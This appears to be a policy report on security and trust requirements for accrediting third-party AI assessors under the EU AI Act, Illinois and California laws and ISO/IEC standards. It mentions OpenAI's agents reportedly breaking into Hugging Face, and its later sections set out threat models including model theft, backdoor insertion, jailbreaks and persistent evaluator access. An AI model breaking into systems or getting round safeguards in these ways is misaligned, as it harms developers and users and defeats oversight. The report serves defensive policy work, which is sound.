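# Security and Trust Requirements for Accrediting Third-Party AI Assessors

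## What accreditation is and where AI needs it

Accreditation is an official finding that an organisation is fit to judge other people's products or management. People rely on the judgement of laboratories that test electrical goods and firms that audit hospitals, and an accreditation authority checks whether those organisations deserve that trust. Accreditation matters for trade as well as safety, because members of the World Trade Organization use it to accept each other's test results without repeating the tests. It has come late to artificial intelligence, but since 2024 legislators in the European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws on the outside assessment of AI, and some of the companies that build the most capable models have voluntarily promised outside checks.

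Accreditation builds on conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Kuch and Kirmes, who both work at Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, describe this process in *AI Certification*. A company can assess itself, a customer can assess its supplier, or an independent third party can carry out the assessment. That third party is called a conformity assessment body, or assessor for short.

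### The chain from developer to government

A manufacturer that wants to sell a household smoke alarm in the EU must hire a notified body to assess it, rather than simply declaring that it works. A notified body is an assessor that a member state has formally put forward to do work that EU law requires. It has samples exposed to test fires, examines the factory's production controls and issues a certificate, after which the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the box. The notified body returns at intervals to check again. Shoppers cannot find out whether its instruments are any good, but the national accreditation body knows because its experts have examined the notified body's methods, equipment and staff. Each member state has one accreditation body, which works under government authority. A notifying authority, usually a ministry or public agency, gives the notified body's name to the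 European Commission and the other member states.

Suppose a company sells software that matches faces in a stadium crowd against a list of banned fans. The EU AI Act of 2024 classes this software as high-risk. Under Article 43, the company may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised European standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, which audits the company's quality management and inspects the technical documentation. The accreditation body from the smoke alarm example also oversees this notified body, as does the same kind of notifying authority.

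The two assessors differ in what they can measure. A European standard specifies how a smoke alarm must respond to a given fire. For AI, Kuch and Kirmes find no agreed measure of when a model is robust or how much bias in a dataset is acceptable. They conclude that assessors of complex systems such as deep neural networks have to work indirectly, by examining how the company manages the system and by monitoring it in use. They call the certification of AI management systems the "only trust anchor available" for such models. They also maintain that the existing international framework is sufficient and that only detailed schemes and test methods are missing. An accreditation body has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the gap they describe is real. That gap also makes accreditation more important, because a reader who cannot check a certificate against a measurement has to rely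 on whoever issued it.

### What assessors do and who approves them

Testing measures a property by a set procedure, for instance by running the face-matching software on a reference set of photographs and counting its errors. In an inspection, an expert examines an item and judges whether it meets the requirements. An audit checks how an organisation works by comparing its records and its staff's answers with fixed criteria. Certification is the assessor's formal statement that a product or organisation meets the requirements, usually based on some mix of these methods. Kuch and Kirmes write that only an accredited third party may certify. But in markets where no law requires accreditation, firms without it do issue certificates, so buyers have to check whether the issuer is accredited.

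"Audit" has a looser meaning in writing about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for work in which outsiders with access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. This meaning also covers testing and inspection.

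ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, publish a separate standard for each kind of body:

- ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies themselves.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers assessors that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers assessors that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories.

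Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body reviews the applicant's procedures, sends experts to watch its staff at work, and repeats this at least every five years. It approves the applicant only for named kinds of assessment, called the scope of accreditation. Scope matters for AI because one system can need several kinds of assessment. Kuch and Kirmes assign inspection or testing to datasets, audits to the developer's organisation, and product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 to the system as a whole. Accreditation as a software laboratory therefore does not show that an organisation can audit an AI developer's management.

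Accreditation is a technical finding and gives an assessor no legal powers. Governments grant those powers through other acts, which people often confuse with accreditation. In designation, a public authority authorises a particular body to do a particular job under a law. Notification is the EU's further step of reporting that body to the Commission and the other member states, after which its certificates are accepted across the single market. A licence is permission that the work legally requires; accountants in California need one from the state's Board of Accountancy. Registration may be only an entry on a public list, but a law can make the entry a condition of trading, in which case registration works much like a light licence. A body can hold one of these approvals and lack the others. "Accreditation authority" is a convenient name for whoever grants any of these approvals, since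 every grantor must decide whether to trust the applicant.

### Where AI needs an outside assessor

The EU AI Act calls for a third-party assessor, known as a notified body, for only some high-risk AI systems. Systems that aren't high-risk need no conformity assessment (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025, *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*), and for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. The third-party route is for biometric systems and for AI inside products, such as medical devices, whose own safety laws already require a notified body. Frontier models fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which gives notified bodies no role.

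Even this route is not yet compulsory. Serban and colleagues give the original dates as 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those tied to regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's provisions on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, so authorities can approve assessors well before any provider has to use one. This gives authorities time to examine applicants properly, but the applicants have little AI work to show.

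The furthest-reaching law for frontier models is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires annual independent audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require such audits. The earlier frontier laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

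The scope of the Illinois audit is less clear. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The engrossed bill, an earlier version posted on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page, limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the developer's published safety framework and accompanying reports. Under that version, the audit would not cover incident reporting, which is in Section 15.

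The developer chooses the auditor, and the audit provisions give the state no say in the choice. The developer is also the one liable for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision explicitly entitling any state body to the unredacted version. An Illinois official who doubted an auditor would therefore have no approval to withdraw and no explicit right to read the full report.

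Two California laws that took their final form on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

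An earlier draft gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model held a certificate would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the plaintiff rebutted that presumption. The enacted law only makes an audit relevant evidence in such cases. It is hard to predict whether many developers will pay for a designated auditor on those terms.

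The second law creates a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registrants must supply specified information and follow rules of conduct, but the legislature's summary mentions no competence test before registration. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of these requirements because of their licence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which must then investigate.

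At the federal level, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is one page long. Each company commits to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, in addition to having internal controls, an internal oversight team and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, and that the companies are to meet and work out standards themselves. Congress may go further. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", as a sign that independent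 audits are under consideration beyond Illinois.

Developers already let outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models, sometimes before release, without a law requiring it. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessment still relies on publicly available information and products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

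Of these regimes, only the EU's uses accreditation in the strict sense, and even there it is optional. Under Article 29 of the AI Act, an organisation applying to become a notified body can submit an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, documents showing that it meets the requirements. California will designate some auditors and register others. Illinois, the White House accord and the private contracts leave the choice of assessor to the developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended creating an accreditation programme for frontier auditors. The most established use of accreditation in AI is voluntary. Companies buy certificates for their AI management systems under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 from accredited assessors, often to satisfy customers or win tenders.

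### Competence, impartiality and security

Kuch and Kirmes define accreditation as attesting to an assessor's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. These criteria suit product testing, where a buyer of smoke alarms might worry that a laboratory cannot measure properly or passes a bad product because the manufacturer pays it. The ISO/IEC standards also require assessors to keep their clients' information confidential. An accreditation body can check this by reading contracts and procedures, but doing so reveals little about how well the assessor could protect that information from a determined thief.

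An assessor could have skilled staff, no financial tie to the developer and a record of accurate reports, yet be owned by a foreign government through a chain of holding companies. That government might want to copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and not care whether the model passes. A conventional impartiality check would miss this threat because it looks for reasons to distort the result, and the government has none. The weights could also be stolen, without affecting the report's accuracy, if an intruder broke into the assessor's servers or an official ordered an employee to hand over a password.

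A laboratory that tests smoke alarms holds a few samples and some drawings, so accreditation could largely set aside the risk that someone would use, rob or coerce it. AI assessors can hold more sensitive material, and not only when they assess frontier models. Annex VII of the AI Act lets a notified body request access to the trained model, including its parameters, once other means of checking have proved insufficient. An authority that approves AI assessors therefore has to consider, in addition to the traditional questions, whether someone could use, rob or coerce an assessor that is competent and appears impartial.

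## What current rules ask of AI assessors

An authority can reject an applicant over doubts about its owners or computer security only if the rules give it grounds. The EU AI Act is the natural place to look for such grounds because it sets binding conditions for assessors and has a public authority enforce them. The conditions draw heavily on product law, and they guard best against the risk most familiar from that law, an assessor too close to the company it assesses.

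### Who decides, and on what papers

Article 28 requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority, which must also monitor the bodies it has put forward. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, the authority may not have conflicts of interest with assessors, sell consultancy or compete with assessors for work. The officials who examine an applicant may not also take the final decision. A state may assign the examining and monitoring to its national accreditation body.

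The authority's staff must have expertise in fields "such as information technologies, AI and law". The list does not include security, so an authority could comply without employing anyone who can trace an assessor's ownership or judge how well it protects its servers. The words "such as" allow the authority to hire people with these skills if the ministry will pay for them.

An applicant submits its accreditation certificate or substitute documents, along with a description of the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system it claims to understand. Article 29 does not require it to list its shareholders, lenders or directors.

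After notification, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the parties and decides. The notification covers the applicant's competence and scope but not its owners, so another government could raise a concern about ownership only if it already knew of one.

### Independence under Article 31

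A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use such systems if it needs them for its own operations. The body also may not do consulting work that could compromise its judgement.

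The rule on competitors could cover some state-owned assessors. If a government owned both an assessor and a company that sells face-matching software, a notifying authority would have a good argument that the assessor was not independent of a competitor when it assessed other sellers of that software. If the government owned no such company and only wanted the software's secrets for its police, the rule would not apply.

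The authority could then try the broader phrases in Article 31. A notified body's structure must "ensure confidence" in its performance, and it must work with "the highest degree of professional integrity". The applicant's lawyers would reply that these phrases concern the quality of assessments, and that legislators who wanted to exclude state-owned bodies could have said so explicitly. I see no clear winner, and a cautious authority would not rest a refusal on these phrases alone. Article 2 leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, so a state might instead rely on a separate law, such as one for screening foreign investment.

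The requirement that a notified body have legal personality under the law of a member state is a weak safeguard, because a foreign group can meet it by setting up a subsidiary there.

### Secrecy, insurance and "suitable" cybersecurity

Notified bodies need documented procedures that keep clients' information confidential, and these must also bind their committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors. The bodies' staff are bound by professional secrecy, except towards the notifying authorities of the state where they work. Under Article 34, those authorities can also demand the provider's documentation, so their files may contain some of the same secrets as the assessor's.

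The confidentiality rule makes an exception when disclosure "is required by law", but Osborne Clarke's text of Article 31 does not specify whose law. If a foreign parent company's home state ordered it to hand over what its European subsidiary had learned, the subsidiary might claim the exception. A court could well reject that claim, because Article 78 ties confidentiality to Union and national law. Still, specifying whose law applies in Article 31 would have removed the ambiguity.

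Article 31 also requires "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The article sets no minimum amount.

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires only that notified bodies satisfy "suitable cybersecurity requirements" for their own computers. The Act does not define "suitable" or name a standard, a type of attacker to withstand or a test to pass. Article 32 partly fills this gap, because an assessor that meets a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published is presumed to satisfy whatever parts of Article 31 the standard covers. Planned guidelines on the competences of assessors and the procedure for designating them may also help. They are listed on IPEX, the platform through which EU parliaments exchange documents.

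Without a common definition, each notifying authority must choose its own. One might accept an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information-security management, while another might test the applicant's network by attacking it. Either designation is valid across the single market, so an applicant with weak security has a reason to incorporate in the country with the least demanding definition.

### What a notified body may see

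How much harm a poorly protected assessor could do depends on what it holds, which Annex VII of the Act governs. For example, the notified body for the company that sells face-matching software to stadiums might suspect that the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. The notified body would start with the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it also has a right to full access to the data sets the company used for training, validation and testing. The company can provide this access remotely, with security safeguards.

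If doubts remain, the notified body can require more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can obtain the trained model and its relevant parameters only on a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

This sequence protects the model better than the data. For a stadium system, the training images may be more sensitive than the model, because they can show the faces of thousands of identifiable people, and the notified body may see them near the start. The sequence also depends on judgement, because the notified body itself argues that other means have failed, and Annex VII does not specify where it must examine the parameters or whether it may keep a copy.

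Article 78 adds a general duty of confidentiality for everyone who applies the Act, including notified bodies. It covers trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. A further paragraph limits data requests to what is strictly necessary, and requires adequate cybersecurity and the deletion of data that is no longer needed. But that paragraph is addressed to "authorities", and it is doubtful whether the word includes a commercial notified body. An assessor could exploit this doubt to keep a client's data for later use.

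Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires security clearance only for officials. Where a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only cleared staff of the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, may read it. Article 43 also keeps private assessors out of the most sensitive work. When face-matching software sold for police use needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. If the same software were sold for use in a stadium, a commercial notified body would assess it, and the Act would not require its staff to hold clearances.

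### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's deadlines, left the Act's Articles 31 and 78 and Annex VII unchanged. It did change how assessors obtain a designation and how much work they will have.

Many likely applicants already assess medical devices, lifts or toys under other EU laws. Where the relevant product law provides for it, these bodies can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. The authority that designated the body under the product law will usually handle the application, and one designation under the AI Act then covers all the listed product laws for which the body is designated. The Omnibus presents this as a way to avoid duplication "while maintaining the same level of scrutiny". Whether security receives the same scrutiny will depend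 on an authority whose experience may be in medical devices or lifts.

The new Annex XIV lists codes for the scope of a designation. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to types of AI technology, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as agentic AI. An authority can use them to approve a body for image recognition and refuse it for generative systems. All the codes concern competence, and none limits a body to less sensitive material, for example by letting it examine documentation but not parameters.

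A transitional rule in Article 43 matters more for security. It lets bodies already designated under a product law assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act. Their earlier designation must have included a check against four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, conflicts of interest, professional integrity and expert staff. The check need not cover the paragraphs on cybersecurity and confidentiality. The cybersecurity omission is more serious, because product laws generally have their own secrecy rules. Annex VII's rights of access also apply on this route, so a body that nobody has checked for cybersecurity could ask for a medical AI's training data and, as a last resort, its parameters.

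It is unclear how long this power to assess lasts. Article 43 gives these bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for an AI Act designation but does not state that their power ends then. The preamble describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the preamble is right, the power ends about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply on 2 August 2028, and few companies will need it. If the power continues while an application is pending, bodies that have not been checked could be doing mandatory assessments. Preambles help courts interpret EU laws but cannot override the articles, so the longer reading is at least arguable.

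Under the Omnibus, notified bodies may also assess systems built by frontier model developers. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for pre-market assessments of certain high-risk systems, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must assign this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can withdraw it immediately if they do it badly. The developer pays the notified body directly. The rule excludes AI in regulated products, which leaves mainly biometric systems.

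If a frontier developer sold an emotion-recognition tool built on its flagship model and needed a third-party assessment, then on a plain reading of Annex VII, a notified body that had exhausted other means could ask for the underlying model's parameters. This case is narrow and may never arise, but it would give an assessor potential access to frontier weights when the only explicit cybersecurity condition on that assessor is that its security be "suitable".

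In the same field, the AI Office may appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor compliance. The new Article 75a requires them to be independent but sets no conditions on their security or ownership.

Other changes reduce the demand for assessors. The European Union has moved machinery to a list of products outside the Act's ordinary assessment rules. It has also narrowed the definition of a safety component and confirmed that a manufacturer need not choose a third-party assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

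### How many bodies have a designation

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in response to the Omnibus that designation procedures under the AI Act can begin only after the EU and the member states adopt implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. If that is correct, no body had been designated at the time, and none will be before 2027.

Team-NB's members want a quick, light procedure, so they have an interest in stressing the delay, but the Omnibus also cites the late creation of national assessment frameworks as a reason for moving the deadlines. Team-NB calculates that less than two years will remain for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess all the medical AI that needs it. With so little time, authorities will be under pressure to pass applicants quickly, and the easiest checks to drop are those that Article 31 does not spell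 out.

### The standard for certifiers of AI management systems

Certifiers of AI management systems work under a separate, voluntary regime. ISO/IEC 42006, first published in July 2025, adds requirements to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation bodies have already adopted it. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists it among the American body's requirements for certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) puts much of the text of ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1 into a checklist for applicants to the Indian body.

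The new standard is stricter than the general one on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management systems, and it may not serve as a client's external data protection officer. It also may not carry out internal audits for a client, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment".

Auditors need at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent auditing experience of at least ten days or three audits. These thresholds are reasonable for checking a company's management. One year of AI-related work would not qualify anyone to test a frontier model, and the standard contains no claim that it would. Certificates must state that they do not authorise product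 labelling.

Insurance cover must be in proportion to the client's turnover, which is a more exact requirement than any in the AI Act. The insurance covers damage caused by the certifier's failings in the certification itself, so it might not cover a client whose source code was stolen from the certifier's laptop.

Before an audit, the certifier has to ask the client whether there is anything it cannot show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit must wait until the two sides arrange access. Their contract must also include agreed safeguards for sensitive information. A large developer will probably negotiate good protection, but a small one may sign whatever the certifier offers, and NABCB's list gives an accreditation body little basis for judging how strong the safeguards are. Under the general standard,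 certifiers must also have processes and, where applicable, equipment and facilities for handling confidential information securely.

ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing, which keeps client material out of other firms' hands, but it does not count the use of freelance auditors under individual contracts as outsourcing. These freelancers must promise confidentiality and report any past or present relationship with an organisation they may audit. All staff must also disclose conflicts of interest they know about. A freelancer who once worked for the client would clearly have to report it, but one who receives money from a foreign ministry would have to report that only if they saw it as a conflict. The personnel clauses require qualifications, experience and training, but no check of identity, criminal record or finances.

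The rules on remote audits have a similar gap. A certifier must analyse the risks beforehand and may not audit remotely if those risks threaten the audit's effectiveness. The list of factors it must consider includes the available infrastructure and the competence of the people involved, but not the risk of someone intercepting the connection.

The general standard lists ownership as a possible source of threats to impartiality, which certifiers must identify and document. It does not require certifiers to name their beneficial owners, meaning the people or states that ultimately own or control them. Clients, however, must tell the certifier when their own ownership changes. Accreditation bodies can fill part of this gap because, under ISO/IEC 17011, accredited assessors must report significant changes to them, which can include a change of owner.

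### Conditions in the American state laws

California and Illinois have not yet produced a comparable set of entry conditions. Auditors seeking designation under SB 813 cannot know in detail what California's agency will examine until it writes its criteria. The agency could still include ownership and security from the start. AB 1405's register will be more useful to an authority concerned with security if auditors must name their owners and someone checks the information they supply.

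Illinois's audit law, SB 315, lets the developer choose its auditor. The first mandatory audits can begin on 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria are due, so developers may not have a state-approved list of auditors to choose from in either state. In practice, the developer's security team will vet the auditor. That team has strong reasons to protect the model's weights but much less reason to worry that an auditor is too friendly to the developer.

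### Requirements compared

The table compares the EU and ISO/IEC rules. "Empty" means the conditions for assessors contain no explicit requirement on that point. The middle column covers bodies that assess AI because they are designated under product law. It shows only which of the AI Act's conditions must already have been checked.

| Requirement | EU AI Act, full designation | EU transitional route | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 |
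|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | Independent of the provider, interested operators and competitors; no conflicting consultancy | Checked | No consultancy or internal audits for clients; certifier must manage conflicts of interest |
| Confidentiality | Documented procedures and professional secrecy; exception where law requires disclosure | Not checked under the AI Act; product-law rules apply | Binding agreements and negotiated safeguards; exception where law requires disclosure |
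| Cybersecurity | "Suitable" requirements, with no definition | Not checked under the AI Act | Secure handling of confidential information; no level of protection set |
| Staff vetting | Empty; competence, integrity and secrecy only | Empty | Empty; qualifications and declared conflicts only |
| Ownership disclosure | Empty | Empty | Ownership listed as a possible threat to impartiality; no duty to name beneficial owners |
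| State control | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The empty cells for ownership are the easiest to fill because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires notified bodies to document who owns and controls them. An authority that handles a joint application for medical devices and AI will therefore have that information on file, but Article 31 of the AI Act does not specify what the authority should do if the owner is a foreign government.

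## Threats to and from an assessor

The rules for AI assessors largely leave authorities to decide what to ask about owners, staff and computer security. An authority needs a reason for each question, because an applicant may object to an intrusive one and somebody has to check the answers. A threat model provides those reasons. It is a written account of what an assessor has that someone might want, who might want it, how they could get it and what harm would follow.

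Two hypothetical applicants show how much the answers can differ. Applicant A certifies the management systems of companies that make hiring software, and its auditors see only documents. Applicant B has 40 staff and has access to the weights of the frontier models it tests. A foreign holding company owns 15% of Applicant B, and a state fund owns 60% of the holding company.

### How to write a threat model

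A threat model has four parts: assets, adversaries, routes and consequences. Applicant A's obvious assets are its clients' documents, which may describe how the software ranks job candidates and which faults remain unfixed. Its power to issue certificates is also an asset, because employers rely on those certificates when they choose software. An authority can easily overlook this power because it isn't a file that someone could steal.

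A client can be the victim of one threat and the adversary in another, because it loses if its list of faults leaks but gains if Applicant A ignores those faults and certifies it anyway. A rival software company might also want the client's documents, and a criminal might threaten to publish them. Routes of attack should be specific enough to check, such as a freelance auditor's laptop or a shared folder that stays open after the audit. Consequences should include harm to people outside the contract. If Applicant A wrongly certifies a client, the qualified job seekers whom the software rejects suffer most, and they will probably never hear of Applicant A.

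It helps to write each threat as one sentence that names an actor, an asset, a route and a consequence. "A rival pays one of Applicant A's freelancers for a client's fault list and uses it to win the client's customers" includes all four. "Applicant B has a foreign shareholder" names only an actor. The authority could instead write, "The state fund has the holding company ask for a seat on Applicant B's board, the new director recommends an engineer, and the engineer copies a client's weights for a developer in the fund's home country."

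The authority can now check each step by reading the shareholders' agreement for a right to a board seat, asking who approves new staff, and finding out whether one engineer acting alone could copy model weights. If any step is impossible, this threat fails, although the state fund may have other routes. The applicant can also respond to specific concerns, which is fairer than being refused because of its shareholder's nationality.

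### Five cases to keep apart

An outsider may steal from an assessor, the assessor may be hostile, a state or owner may coerce it, a client may induce it to pass systems that should fail, or it may cause harm by accident. An accrediting authority should consider these cases separately, because evidence that resolves one can be useless for another.

Theft is the best-documented threat to an assessor. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May, attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems, tried stolen login details, scanned newly launched services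 and sent phishing messages to staff, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*.

The stolen key worked only for public models. In May, someone tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. After an investigation with its security consultants, METR (2026) believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, and it calls both near-misses. But an assessor can report only the intrusions it notices, and a spy who quietly read test results would leave much less of a usage record than thieves who used up $600,000 of credits.

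Thieves may also get in through a contractor. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

A hostile assessor, or a hostile employee of an honest one, could steal a developer's secrets without breaking in. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer, could take its secrets to rivals, according to unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Developers would gain from more control over evaluators whether or not the danger is real, so their worry is weak evidence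 of it. The ban on working at two developers at once would also do little against an evaluator who collects secrets for a government, since one posting may be enough.

Coercion can compromise an assessor even if all its managers and staff are honest. A security service might order the assessor to hand over files, or an owner might replace its managers until one complies. Either would use a state link, which is any tie that lets a government direct an assessor: shares, board seats, funding, contracts, staff or legal compulsion. References and a clean record reveal little about this threat, because the assessor behaves well until the order comes. The owner's home country may forbid staff to mention the order, so the authority has to find the state link before anyone uses it.

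Developers can influence an assessor's findings without bribery. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, would limit the financial pressure by requiring that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier companies, have no other significant business with them, and refuse any payment contingent on their findings. Assessors that met all these conditions could still face pressure because they would need developers to invite them back.

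METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, felt that pressure when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Few assessors would volunteer this, so I give the admission considerable weight.

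Even without an adversary, an assessor that reuses its tests can pass a mistake to several clients at once. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). The vendor traced its clients' disclosures to one faulty test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

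### The RUSI taskforce's risk categories

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map what can go wrong when outsiders test frontier models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws mainly on three online workshops that the taskforce held between October and December 2025. Participants included AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some of them from frontier developers. The workshops and separate consultations with individual experts involved 39 people in all. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026, and RUSI published the report that May.

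Google supported the project, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. As a frontier developer, Google has an interest in how much outsiders may see. The paper argues against blanket restrictions on access, so Google's support has not produced an obvious tilt in its favour. The support may have had a subtler effect, because most of the risks the paper maps are losses that a developer could suffer.

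The taskforce's seven categories are:

- Model theft, in which an adversary gets a working copy of the model. The thief may copy the weights or use distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about the developer's training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation, in which an adversary alters the model itself, for instance by inserting a hidden backdoor. The change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.
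- Jailbreak or safety bypass, in which an adversary gets round the safety controls with crafted inputs and leaves the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure, in which an error or a weak procedure reveals sensitive information.
- Credential compromise, in which an adversary obtains an evaluator's login details and uses them to reach further into the system.
- Access persistence, in which an evaluator's access stays open after the agreed period and an adversary exploits it.

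Hurel and colleagues add that the other risks could lead to weaponisation, the use of a model's capabilities for real-world harm such as cyberattacks.

These categories cover theft and accidents well. They cover hostile assessors less well, because the lists of likely culprits include evaluators only under access persistence, and only "compromised" ones. No category covers an order from an owner or an undeserved pass for the model.

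In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues count this as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend it. But the case is hard to classify because whoever uploaded the files probably did so on purpose, and an authority that had vetted the recipients would want to know who it was.

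### The Access–Risk Matrix

How much an evaluator could take or damage depends on what it can access. Hurel and colleagues use three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator sends the model questions and sees its answers. AL2 adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may include fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data). AL3 gives access to the full internals, including the weights, along with the training data and detailed development documents.

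The paper's main result is a table that crosses types of access with types of risk. The summary refers to six types of access and the main list has seven, while the table has eight because it separates training data from evaluation data.

A High rating means this type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access makes the threat meaningfully easier, and Low means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. A dash marks combinations rated not applicable.

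| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, writing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
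| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

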